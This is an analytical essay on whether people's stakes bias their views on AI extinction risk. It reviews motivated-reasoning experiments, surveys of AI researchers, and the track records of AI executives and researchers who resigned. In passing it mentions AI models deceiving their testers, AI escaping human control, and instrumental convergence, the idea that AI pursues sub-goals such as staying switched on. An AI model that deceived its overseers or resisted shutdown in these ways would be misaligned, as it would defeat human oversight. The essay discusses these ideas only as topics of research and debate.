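The same table works for reassurance if the signs are reversed. Martin gains by calling AI safe, so his reassurance is weak evidence, but a warning from him would be strong evidence. Much of the dispute over Dario Amodei and Sam Altman is about which row of the table they belong in. Their admirers think that a chief executive who calls the product dangerous is risking sales and inviting regulation, while their critics think the warning is an advertisement. Both groups could accept the arithmetic and still disagree about how strong the evidence from the warning is.

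Combining the views of several experts takes more care. If two experts with no stake reach their views independently, their ratios multiply to 16 and the estimate rises to 64%. With three it reaches 88%. The ratios can't be multiplied this way if a donor chose the experts. Suppose that in a field of 100 experts with no stake, 80 would warn if the danger were real and 20 would warn even if it weren't. A donor who wants 20 signatures on an open letter can get them in either case, so the letter's likelihood ratio is 1. Someone who knows only that it has 20 signatures should stay at 10%, even though every signer is sincere and nobody took a bribe. An investor could find 20 sceptics just as reliably, since 20 of the 100 would fail to warn even about a real danger. To learn anything from such a letter, a reader needs to know how many people the organisers asked and how many refused.

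### How people reason towards what they want

The odds that an interest has shaped what someone says depend on how often such an interest leads people to say something they would not otherwise say. Some of these people lie, but psychologists have mostly studied those who come to believe what they say.

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) gives the standard account. Ziva Kunda was then a psychologist at Princeton, and the US National Institute of Mental Health supported her work. She defined a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning, including the wish to be accurate. Most people now use "motivated reasoning" to mean reasoning in which the person wants a particular conclusion.

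Kunda argues that people with such a wish still try to build a case that would persuade an impartial observer, and accept the conclusion they want only if they can find evidence for it. The wish affects how they search for that evidence. A student who wants to believe that she will do well remembers her good marks more readily than her bad ones, and perhaps works out a theory about why people with her personality succeed. She feels objective because she doesn't notice that a different wish would have brought different memories to mind.

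If Kunda is right, motivated reasoning influences beliefs most when the evidence is thin or disputed. A clever person can make a respectable case either way on whether a future AI system could escape human control, so what they want to be true can determine which case they make. Expertise may not protect against this, since experts know more facts and arguments that they can use to defend the conclusion they want.

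Kunda also reviewed experiments in which people reasoned more carefully when they expected to justify their judgements to others, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence. This suggests that a hostile interview with an AI executive or a campaigner comes too late to improve the thinking behind a position the interviewee formed years ago.

A person may want a belief to be true for reasons other than money. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a review by the psychologists Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), discusses a coffee drinker who hears that coffee is unhealthy. She may resist the news because she enjoys coffee or because drinking it is part of her identity. Some researchers think material interests matter only through identity, though the review treats the question as open. If those researchers are right, salaries are the wrong thing to measure. A safety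 researcher who gave up her pay or an engineer who sold his shares could still be biased by identity, because she had spent ten years warning people and he had built the models.

### Why disagreement is not proof of bias

Motivated reasoning is surprisingly hard to demonstrate. Kunda recounts that critics in the 1970s pointed out that prior beliefs could explain the results of every experiment that claimed to find it. Someone who takes credit for a success may do so because he wants to believe he earned it, or because his own efforts have usually brought him success and he reasonably expects that they did so again. Some theorists concluded that no experiment of the usual kind could distinguish between the two explanations.

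Suppose Clara and Martin both think there is a 50% chance that a new model is dangerous, and its developer then publishes a test in which the model behaved well. Both think the company would publish such a result 90% of the time if the model were safe. If the model were dangerous, Martin thinks the company would do so only 20% of the time, while Clara thinks it would still manage to 80% of the time. By the same calculation as before, Martin's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous falls to 18%, and Clara's falls only to 47%.

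Martin and Clara have both followed the rules of probability and differ only in how far they trust the company. But to an observer, Martin welcoming the good news and Clara shrugging it off would look like motivated reasoning. Different starting beliefs can have a similar effect. A man whose bathroom scales read 20 kilograms concludes that the scales are broken, and someone who is already very confident about AI can reasonably suspect a flaw in a study that contradicts her.

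This is the identification problem, in which the same behaviour fits both a biased and an unbiased mind. The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath raised it in 2019 about research on climate change opinions, and Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand did so in 2020 about research on political beliefs. Clara may still be biased. Her reaction to one test can't show whether her distrust of the company grew out of an old wish to think badly of it or from watching it break its promises.

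### Assigning an interest by chance

An experimenter can avoid this problem by assigning people an interest at random. Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, economists at Carnegie Mellon University, and their colleagues did this with a mock lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after a collision that no witness saw. Each student read the same 27 pages of testimony and played either the motorcyclist or the driver. The students guessed how much a judge who had read the same pages awarded, and earned a small bonus if they came close, so they had no reason to bluff. They also said what settlement they would consider fair, and then tried to negotiate one.

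*Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reports that 80 undergraduates and 80 law students took part in the original 1993 experiment. Those who played the motorcyclist guessed an award $14,527 higher, on average, than those who played the driver, and thought a fair settlement would be $17,709 higher. The judge awarded $30,560, so the two sides' guesses differed by almost half the actual award.

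The experiment assigned roles at random, so the two groups should have started with similar beliefs about road accidents and similar trust in the witnesses. The role must have caused the gap, but it is less certain that a wish to win did. A student who knows that she will soon have to argue for the motorcyclist may look for his best points as she reads, and then remember them when she guesses the award. Each side did recall more arguments in its own favour.

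In a version published in 1995, some students learned their roles only after they had read the file and made their guesses. The reasoning was that it should be easier to read evidence in a biased way than to distort an honest estimate afterwards, as Autor (2006) explains in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Pairs who knew their roles from the start did settle less often. The team's supporters included the Russell Sage Foundation, the National Science Foundation and the Shell Oil Foundation, none of which had an obvious stake in the result.

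More than twenty years later, Hippel and Hoeppner repeated this version in a computer laboratory (*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, 2019). Knowing their role first again made participants less likely to settle, but the effect was much smaller. A Bayesian analysis of the old and new evidence combined leaned towards no effect. They still called the replication successful, partly because the way participants weighed the legal arguments fully accounted for the difference in settlements. The direction of the original result therefore looks more reliable than its size.

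Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, repeated the lawsuit with 98 business students and asked half of them to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing. Among those who did, the two sides' guesses differed by $4,676 and 4% of pairs failed to settle, compared with $21,783 and 35% among the rest. The researchers had earlier tried telling people about the bias, which did not help. Those they warned expected their opponent to be biased but thought they themselves were immune. Readers who learn about motivated reasoning and immediately think of the other camp are making the same mistake.

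Listing weaknesses has limits too. In their own study, funded by the University of Connecticut's research foundation, Stark and Milyavsky gave the case to 468 law students at twelve American schools, this time asking each to act as a lawyer for one side. Students who disliked uncertainty were more biased. Listing weaknesses brought the two sides' predictions of the award closer together but did not reduce their disagreement about what would be fair. Disputes about AI involve both kinds of judgement, so Clara and Martin might move closer on how likely a disaster is while still disagreeing about who should bear the cost of preventing it.

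### Messages that carry no information

In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), Michael Thaler, an economist then at Princeton, instead gave people evidence from which an unbiased person would learn nothing. A Harvard Business School fellowship and the Mindich research fund supported him. In June 2018 he recruited Americans through an online marketplace for small tasks, and 987 passed his attention and comprehension checks.

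In one question, participants learned that the rate of murder and manslaughter was 54 per million people in 2008, just before Barack Obama became president, and were asked to guess the rate in 2016. They had to choose a number they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. Each then received a message, either that the true answer was higher than their guess or that it was lower. The message came from one of two sources, one always right and the other always wrong, and participants had to judge which had sent it.

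A Republican who guessed 60 was saying that the true number is equally likely to be higher or lower. Whatever he believes about crime or newspapers, he should therefore expect the honest source and the dishonest source to be equally likely to tell him "higher". His answer about which source sent the message should be the same whichever message he gets.

Instead, people thought a message that suited their party was 9 percentage points more likely to have come from the honest source than one that didn't. The difference appeared on eight of the nine political topics, including immigration, climate change and gun laws, and was larger among strong partisans. On neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, trust fell in between. A second experiment with new participants a year later gave the same main results.

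Participants also trusted the dishonest source more than the honest one on political topics, by 6 points. When someone's guess was too high, the dishonest source always said that the truth was even higher. People who wanted to believe in a high number had probably guessed too high already, so they welcomed that message. Thaler takes this as a sign that the original errors came partly from earlier motivated reasoning.

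This is cleaner evidence than the mock lawsuit that a wish shaped a belief, because it leaves little room for innocent explanations. But the wish was mostly party loyalty, and nobody's income depended on the murder rate. Nine points is also a moderate distortion, and someone with a bias of that size would still change his mind if the evidence were strong. Giving the same test to staff at AI companies and safety nonprofits would be more useful than making more accusations. A researcher could ask them, for instance, in what share of trials a particular model had deceived its testers.

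### Arithmetic with AI in the table

Sebastian Hemesath and Markus Tepe, political scientists at Saarland University and the University of Bremen, asked people about AI directly in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* (2025). They showed German adults the results of an invented evaluation and asked which of two methods had done better. One version compared how well clerks and an AI system issued residents' parking permits.

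| Who processed the application | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised clerks | 348 | 98 | 78% |
| Artificial intelligence | 202 | 41 | 83% |

Participants did not see the last column and had to work it out. The clerks have more satisfied customers, so a hasty reader will pick them, but the AI system has the better rate. Other participants saw the figures swapped, so the clerks had the better rate. A control group saw the same numbers with the neutral labels "Municipality A" and "Municipality B". Everyone had already answered a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI.

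In the first study, with 1,692 participants, attitudes to AI made no difference in the control group. When the labels mentioned AI, people whose attitudes strongly favoured the correct answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to find it than the control group, and people whose attitudes strongly opposed it were over 20 points less likely. The pattern was similar in a second study, with 2,464 participants, for the safety of self-driving cars. For software that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, people were less accurate when the results were unwelcome, but no more accurate when they were welcome. People's views on stricter AI regulation mattered much less than their feelings about AI, and had no clear effect in the parking case.

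Hemesath and Tepe treat these results as motivated reasoning, and the control group rules out differences in numerical skill as the explanation. But only 52% of answers in the parking study were correct, when guessing would get about 50%, so many participants were probably guessing. Someone who can't work out the rates, but thinks from experience that clerks are better than machines, has a sensible reason to guess "clerks" whatever she wants to be true. So the identification problem has partly returned. The study is still good evidence that a table of results will not settle an argument about AI among people who already have feelings about it, whether they are enthusiasts or sceptics.

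### Professionals with more to lose

None of these experiments tested professionals with a career or a fortune at stake. The participants were students, online workers and members of a survey panel. They held their assigned interests for about an hour and could gain a few dollars, a better grade or a gift card. An AI researcher may hold shares worth millions, have worked on the subject for ten years and have friends who all agree with her. She also chose her employer, whereas the participants were assigned their interests at random.

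Research on other professions provides some evidence. *More Than a Feelin'*, an article on how lawyers decide whether to settle, describes psychological experts who assessed how dangerous criminal defendants were. Given the same facts, those who believed that the prosecution had hired them gave higher risk scores than those who believed the defence had. A consultant hired by an AI company or a safety group to write a report is in a similar position. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also reviews a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which found self-serving judgements of fairness where real salaries were at issue. But that study was not an experiment, and negotiators may make self-serving claims as a tactic without believing them.

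Experience does not seem to cure the bias. Stark and Milyavsky cite a study of California civil trials in which 61% of plaintiffs and 24% of defendants had turned down a settlement better than what they got in court. Lawyers with more years of practice did no better. The figures exaggerate the problem, because cases in which both sides judged well tend to settle before trial. Another team had practising lawyers list weaknesses in their actual cases, but it did not work. The team suggested that people who are more invested in the outcome may resist such corrections more.

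Larger stakes might also make people more careful. An investor who misjudges how fast AI is improving loses money, so he has a strong reason to be right about that. People have a much weaker incentive to judge the risk of catastrophe accurately. If Martin is wrong about that risk, the harm falls on everyone, and he collects profits until it happens. Clara may draw her salary for decades before anyone can be sure she was wrong, whereas a trial lawyer learns the verdict when the trial ends.

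So the experiments justify suspecting that interests affect what people in the AI debate believe, but they can't show whether an interest has affected a particular person's beliefs, or by how much. An accuser needs evidence about that person to show either.

### A checklist for accusations of bias

The following steps won't prove that someone is biased, but an accusation that fails most of them deserves little attention.

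1. Name the interest and the mechanism. Say what the person gains, roughly how much, and how this particular view brings the gain about. "He works in technology" is not a mechanism. "Her employer would close if its donors stopped worrying about AI" is.
2. Reverse the sign. Imagine the same person saying the opposite, and see whether the accusation fits equally well. If an AI company's warning is advertising and its reassurance is an attempt to avoid regulation, then the motive fits anything the company could say and cannot explain why it said this.
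3. Compare people who have the stake with similar people who don't. If a view is equally common in both groups, the stake probably has little to do with it.
4. Look at what the person thought before the stake arose. An older view points to a selection effect, although the stake may since have made the view harder to give up.
5. Look for costly acts. Someone who gives up money or standing for a view has probably not adopted it for the money. Subtract whatever the act brought in, because leaving a job in protest can also make a person famous.
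6. Do all of this to your own side, and write down the results. Merely knowing about the bias did not help the people in the mock lawsuit.

The first two steps require only honesty, and they are enough to dismiss many accusations. The next three require facts about people's careers and opinions, which are often hard to get.

### MIRI's salaries and Mechanize's business

An online exchange in early 2026 is a good test case because commenters pointed to interests on both sides. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up whose long-term aim is to automate all valuable work, had written an essay arguing against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that advanced AI could kill everyone. One reader found the essay's arguments reasonable but could not trust them because the founders ran a company devoted to speeding up AI. Another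 replied that MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that they would lose this income if they announced that the risk was low.

Both groups are accused of having a financial interest in what they argue. Mechanize's founders could become extremely rich if the company succeeds, but the essay is only loosely connected to that outcome. One founder pointed out that building the company would do much more for his wealth than writing about AI risk. An essay might still help a little, by attracting staff or making regulation less likely. The sums at MIRI are far smaller, but they depend more directly on what its staff argue, because donors support the institute for its warnings. A defender answered that the salaries were ordinary for the AI industry and that Soares, a former engineer at Google and Microsoft, could easily earn as much elsewhere. That weakens the charge against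 Soares. It is harder to say what Yudkowsky could earn elsewhere, and the participants disagreed wildly about it.

Both accusations are less convincing once we consider that critics could also have alleged a selfish motive for the opposite position. If Mechanize's founders had warned that AI was dangerous, critics could have called it marketing. The founder who replied said he could have started a company with a safety brand and done the same research. If Yudkowsky had announced that some laboratory's plan was safe, critics could have said that the laboratory had bought him. One participant thought such an endorsement would be worth billions of dollars to an AI company. Another thought this was close to nonsense, and a third was ready to bet $10,000 that Anthropic would not pay $3 billion for one. If the first participant is even slightly right, MIRI's leaders have a financial reason to become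 less worried, whereas the accusation is that money gives them a reason to be worried.

The exchange did not compare people with and without these stakes, and a handful of people at two organisations would be too few for such a comparison. The histories of two of them are more helpful, because each seems to have held his belief before he had a financial stake in it. The Mechanize founder said he had argued against AI risk in hundreds of posts and conversations since at least 2023 and had not planned to start an AI company until shortly before he did. Yudkowsky says he decided in 2001 that making AI safe might be a problem in its own right, while his main financial backer was funding him to build powerful AI as fast as possible.

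That answers the charge of lying for money well, but it only partly answers the charge of motivated reasoning. One participant observed that people will give up a lot to keep a consistent story about themselves. A founder who came to fear AI would have to abandon his company, and if Yudkowsky stopped fearing it, he would have to tell thousands of people that he had frightened them for nothing.

There is a little evidence of people acting against their own interests, nearly all of it on Yudkowsky's side. In 2001 he risked losing a backer's support by telling the backer that the plan had a serious flaw. He also says he once received a gift of cryptocurrency, separate from his salary, that was meant partly to leave him free to change his mind. Such a gift reduces the financial pressure to keep a belief, but not the pressure to protect a reputation. The Mechanize founder argued that staying silent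 would have been easier for him, which may be true, but a start-up also benefits from attention.

The person who brought up MIRI's salaries in effect applied the last step on the checklist. They raised the figures to show how easily the accusation can be turned on the accuser, not to claim that either side was corrupt. On the evidence in the exchange, money is a poor explanation of why either side holds its view. Attachment to a position could be affecting both sides, but nobody had a way to measure it. Neither side's latest statement counts for much as testimony, because anyone who knew these people could have predicted it. That leaves the essay's arguments, which readers could have checked without knowing anyone's salary. At one point in the discussion, a participant counted only one comment that had tried to check them.

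## Whether experts' views on AI risk follow their financial stakes

The exchange about MIRI and Mechanize involved too few people to show whether opinions about AI correlate with income. AI researchers as a whole are a better test, because some work for AI companies, some for safety groups, and many for universities that gain little from either answer. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) starts from that comparison. Alexander published the essay five weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, in reply to people who thought the alarm was a trick to raise share prices.

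Alexander argues that experts outside the AI companies are as worried as those inside, and that the leaders who now warn of disaster did so before they had companies. He also says the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb". Alexander, a psychiatrist with a popular newsletter, has taken a side in the debate. In 2025 he helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast and possibly fatal AI progress, with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose resignation from OpenAI is part of Alexander's evidence.

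Most of that evidence bears on whether people are lying, so it leaves the argument about bootleggers and Baptists alone.

### What surveys of researchers found

Alexander cites AI Impacts' 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, to show that unaffiliated experts worry about AI. The respondents had presented papers at large AI conferences, and most were academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered, and 72% said safety research should have a higher priority. The survey was the fourth round of a series that Katja Grace and her colleagues began in 2016.

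AI Impacts has received grants from Open Philanthropy, and MIRI hosted it in its early years. So a group that the accused donors helped fund supplied the best-known evidence that independent researchers are worried. After the 2023 round, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the link to effective altruism and objected that the question's wording promotes the idea of an AI apocalypse.

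In that 2023 round, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability of future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their median answer as 5% and their mean as 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. If more than half the respondents chose 10% or above a year later, the median had at least doubled. New models may have alarmed people, but some of the rise could come from comparing different versions of the question, since AI Impacts asks about extinction in several ways.

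The larger worry is that the people who replied may not represent the field. About 15% of the people whom AI Impacts invited in 2023 took part, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the response rates in other rounds as very similar. Suppose the group writes to 10,000 researchers, 1,500 reply, and 750 of those put the chance of disaster at 5% or more. If worried and unworried researchers are equally likely to reply, about half the field holds that view. If everyone who didn't reply puts the chance below 5%, only 7.5% of the field does.

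The truth is presumably somewhere between, but self-selection can have a large effect. Before a public event at Harvard about existential risk from AI, attendees answered an adapted version of the same question, and their mean estimate was 50.5%. A letter to everyone who published at certain conferences should attract fewer people who already believe in the risk than a lecture does. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, also compared how readily different groups replied in 2023. That check is sensible, but it can't show what the people who didn't reply think.

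*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a rival survey, seems at first to contradict AI Impacts. The team, from University College London, thinks extreme predictions get too much attention in the public debate. In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take part. Of these, 7.6% started the questionnaire, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% of researchers named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, and misinformation and job losses also ranked far above existential risk.

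These results are compatible. A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction some day may still write "fake news", because fake news is already here. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. They counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety problems (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. The five categories total at most 12%, since one answer could fall into more than one of them. At 12%, these broader worries would rank slightly ahead of malicious use, although many people who wrote about control may not have meant anything like extinction.

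Still, 87% of the same researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. The typical academic in these surveys thinks a catastrophe is possible but is still glad to work on AI. Safety professionals are much more pessimistic. In February 2026, 59 people who were due to attend a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, five times the median of AI researchers in 2023. The later date may explain part of the gap. Selection probably explains much of the rest, because few people who think the risk is 1% make a career of preventing it.

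Surveys from 2026 also found alarm, but they measured other things. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026), Sandle reported that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone could favour that policy because of concerns about unemployment or cyberattacks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But the study's definition of "catastrophic" includes financial losses above $100 billion, which a bad enough computer failure could cause without killing anyone.

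### Company staff compared with academics

Alexander says that experts outside AI companies are "just as concerned" as those inside. His survey figures can't establish this because they cover a single, mostly academic group. Testing the claim would require comparing the answers of company staff with those of academics.

O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers at firms with those at universities on several questions. Those at firms were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype as their greatest worry (7% versus 4%), which would be strange if they were part of a campaign to exaggerate what AI can do. However, "firms" includes any company whose staff publish AI papers, so the category groups Anthropic with very different employers, such as a bank with a fraud-detection team.

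The difference seems to be reversed at the frontier laboratories. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers came from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and from universities including Berkeley and Princeton. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Twenty-five interviews are too few to give reliable percentages, and Krueger wants stricter rules on AI, but other evidence also suggests that concern is common inside the laboratories. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support developing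 tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research.

People at the leading laboratories may expect more from AI, and fear it more, than academics do. One possible explanation is that they own shares, which could influence their views. Another is that the laboratories hire people who already believe AI will be powerful. A third is that the staff are better informed, because they use models that nobody outside has seen.

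The third explanation has gained some support. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Open Philanthropy has helped to fund, regularly polls a panel of experts about AI. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of laboratory leaders' predictions. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of these problems in September 2026. The insiders' high expectations were therefore at least partly informed, but this result doesn't show that they are right about extinction.

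*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects prominent people's estimates of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe. The table adds each person's current or former job.

| Person | Estimate | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | over 95% | Works at MIRI |
| Dan Hendrycks | over 80% | Directs the Center for AI Safety |
| Paul Christiano | 46% | Left OpenAI and founded a research nonprofit |
| Elon Musk | 10–30% | Runs an AI company |
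| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Runs an AI company |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | University researcher |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Left Google in 2023 |
| Yann LeCun | under 0.01% | Runs an AI company |

People at nonprofits give the highest figures. Musk and Amodei give about the same range as the two scientists below them, and the third company head gives the lowest figure. The sample is poor because these people are famous partly for their opinions, and they do not all mean the same thing by catastrophe. Even one person's estimate is unstable, since Alexander quotes Hinton at "between 10% and 50%". Still, running an AI company clearly does not determine what estimate a person gives.

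### What the founders said before they had companies

Alexander's second claim is about dates, which outsiders can check. His earliest document is a 62-page record, dated 27 October 2013, of a conversation about MIRI's strategy among Amodei, Yudkowsky and others. Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford and had no job in technology. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed yet.

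The record shows that Amodei took the subject seriously well before he could make money from it. It is weaker evidence of how likely he thought a catastrophe was, since people also go to such meetings to disagree. His July 2017 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast leaves less doubt. He said that he mainly worked on safety at OpenAI, where the safety team consisted of himself and Christiano. He worried about an arms race between developers and hoped to make them cooperate. OpenAI was still a nonprofit and had no shares to sell.

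That year Amodei also hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. According to a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Hedley proposed to executives that AI labs form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win. So the coordinated slowdown that Amodei publicly proposed in September 2026 resembles an idea he was promoting inside OpenAI nine years earlier, against a colleague who thought it bad for business.

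Sam Altman's record is less clear. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By June he was helping to found OpenAI, so his warning came only a few months before he had a stake in the company. He became more optimistic after ChatGPT made OpenAI famous. In November 2023 he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct," and an essay he published in September 2024 did not mention extinction.

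Altman's shift may have been self-interested. In 2015, talk of danger could attract donors and idealistic engineers to a new nonprofit, and by 2024 the company needed investors and feared regulation. Or he may have changed his mind as he watched how the models behaved. Either way, the sequence fits poorly with the theory that warnings of extinction are advertising, because Altman said least about extinction when he had the most to sell. The shift is also a reason not to treat his 2015 post as proof of what he believes now.

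The early statements therefore make it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fear to promote Anthropic, and they are weaker evidence of Altman's sincerity. They don't rule out later bias. In Amodei's case, bias is most likely to affect his beliefs that a careful company should build AI despite the danger and that Anthropic is careful enough. His shares give him a strong reason to hold both beliefs, but little reason to think that AI is dangerous. In 2017 he feared a race between developers, and four years later he co-founded another developer. He may have been right that the race would happen with or without him, but his fortune depends on that judgement, and his 2013 statements are not evidence that it is unbiased.

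Mark Zuckerberg's behavior supports Alexander's remaining claim, that the plots would be stupid. In 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting and tried to persuade him to tone down his warnings. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by moving into AI. He had a great deal of money at stake, and he evidently thought the warnings were bad for business.

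This is the weakest of the three steps. Companies sometimes adopt bad strategies, and a strategy that would be foolish for Facebook might suit a small laboratory that needed attention. Alexander's reply also works only against people who allege a plan, and Lennard and Kayser-Bril don't allege one.

### What Hinton, Kokotajlo and Coxon gave up

Some of those who warn have paid for it, which makes their warnings stronger evidence. Alexander's three main cases differ in what they cost.

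Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun for work on deep learning, left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI. Alexander says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, which is misleading about Hinton, who had worked for Google for ten years. Hinton was 75 and could afford to retire, so the money he gave up probably mattered little to him. It was harder for him to say that the work he was famous for might destroy humanity, which few scientists have a motive to believe about their own discoveries.

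Kokotajlo took a larger financial risk. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI withdrew the threat after journalists reported on it, so he did not lose the shares. The test of his sincerity is what he expected when he refused. He now puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%.

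Coxon's financial sacrifice is harder to estimate. Alexander thinks he "likely" gave up millions of dollars in equity by leaving Anthropic. Employees who resign usually keep the shares they have already earned and lose the rest, so the sum depends on details that Coxon has not made public. If he kept some shares, his posts threatened their value while the company was preparing to go public. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) also reproduces a post in which he says that senior people at the companies choose their words for the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If the warnings were advertising, one would expect them to be more dramatic in public than in private.

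The benefits of resigning have to be subtracted from its financial cost. Coxon was unknown on 7 September and within days was the best-known AI researcher of his generation. Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, credited his resignation with putting AI safety in the spotlight. Kokotajlo founded a nonprofit that warns about AI, and Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, also founded a nonprofit. Some people value such status highly, but it was uncertain beforehand, since most people who resign on principle get no attention. An Anthropic employee in 2026 who wanted fame or money had safer ways to get them.

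The more serious limit is that the people who leave have selected themselves. Alexander mentions dozens of others, but thousands have worked at these companies, and a researcher who concludes that the danger is exaggerated has no reason to resign or post about it. Thirty resignations would be good evidence that those thirty people were sincere, but weak evidence of what the staff as a whole think. Sincerity also doesn't make someone a good forecaster. Christiano said in September 2026 that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). His career makes it hard to dismiss this as salesmanship, but it doesn't show that his forecast is right.

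### The same tests for sceptics

Alexander notes in brackets that LeCun, the only member of the Turing Award trio who isn't worried about AI risk, "runs a $3 billion AI company". The remark invites readers to infer that LeCun's views follow his financial stake, though Alexander tells them in the rest of the essay not to infer this about Amodei.

There is little record of LeCun's views on AI risk from before he had a financial stake. He joined Facebook in 2013, and the following year he was among the researchers Zuckerberg brought in to help change Musk's mind about AI risk. Most of his public dismissals of AI takeover date from his time at the company. That looks worse than Amodei's record, but the comparison is slightly unfair. Few scientists had any reason to discuss the subject publicly before 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made it prominent, and people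 who think an idea is silly rarely write about it at length.

LeCun's departure from Meta, as Facebook was by then called, is more helpful evidence. He had argued for years that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, but Meta was spending billions on them. At the end of 2025 he left to start a company that would pursue a different approach. He gave up a powerful position for the technical view behind much of his scepticism about AI risk, since someone who thinks today's models can't become very intelligent has little reason to fear them. Like the people who left on the other side of the debate, he also gained, because investors paid generously for a share in his company. His opinion about extinction did not change when he left, so Meta's interests do not seem to have been the reason he held it.

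Other industry sceptics offer weaker evidence. Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, told a journalist in 2023 that AI was only processing data and that he had never worried about it. Both men may well believe what they said, but neither has a record from before he had a stake, and neither has given up anything for his view. By the standard that makes Coxon's testimony strong, theirs is close to worthless.

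But scepticism is also common among experts without an industry stake. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for example, are academics at Princeton. In the London survey, most of the academics had worries unrelated to extinction. The argument that the warnings are not a corporate product because unaffiliated researchers share them therefore applies equally to the doubts.

### Disagreement without a motive

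The simplest alternative to these accusations is that people expect different things of AI because they have different ideas about how the world works. A survey of 111 AI experts published in 2025 found two clusters of opinion. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. Of the 111 experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue certain sub-goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goal is.

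The least worried experts were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Safety advocates like this result because it suggests that doubters would worry if they read more. But doubt could equally explain the unfamiliarity, since people seldom learn the vocabulary of a field they think is mistaken. Neither explanation involves experts' financial stakes.

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reaches a similar conclusion by analysing arguments made by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. It used several language models to break these arguments into premises, which could be definitions, facts, claims about causes, or moral judgements. On existential risk, the two sides differed mainly about causes. Optimists tended to think that engineers design a complex system and can therefore correct it, while pessimists thought that dangerous behaviour can emerge without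 anyone designing it. On jobs, they disagreed about whether theories based on past technologies apply to AI. The two sides did not differ significantly on moral values.

The method shows that the argument is about a substantive question, but it can't rule out a hidden interest, because people on podcasts don't cite their shareholdings as a reason for their views. If Kunda is right that people build a respectable case for whatever they want to believe, a motivated reasoner would also argue about emergence and design.

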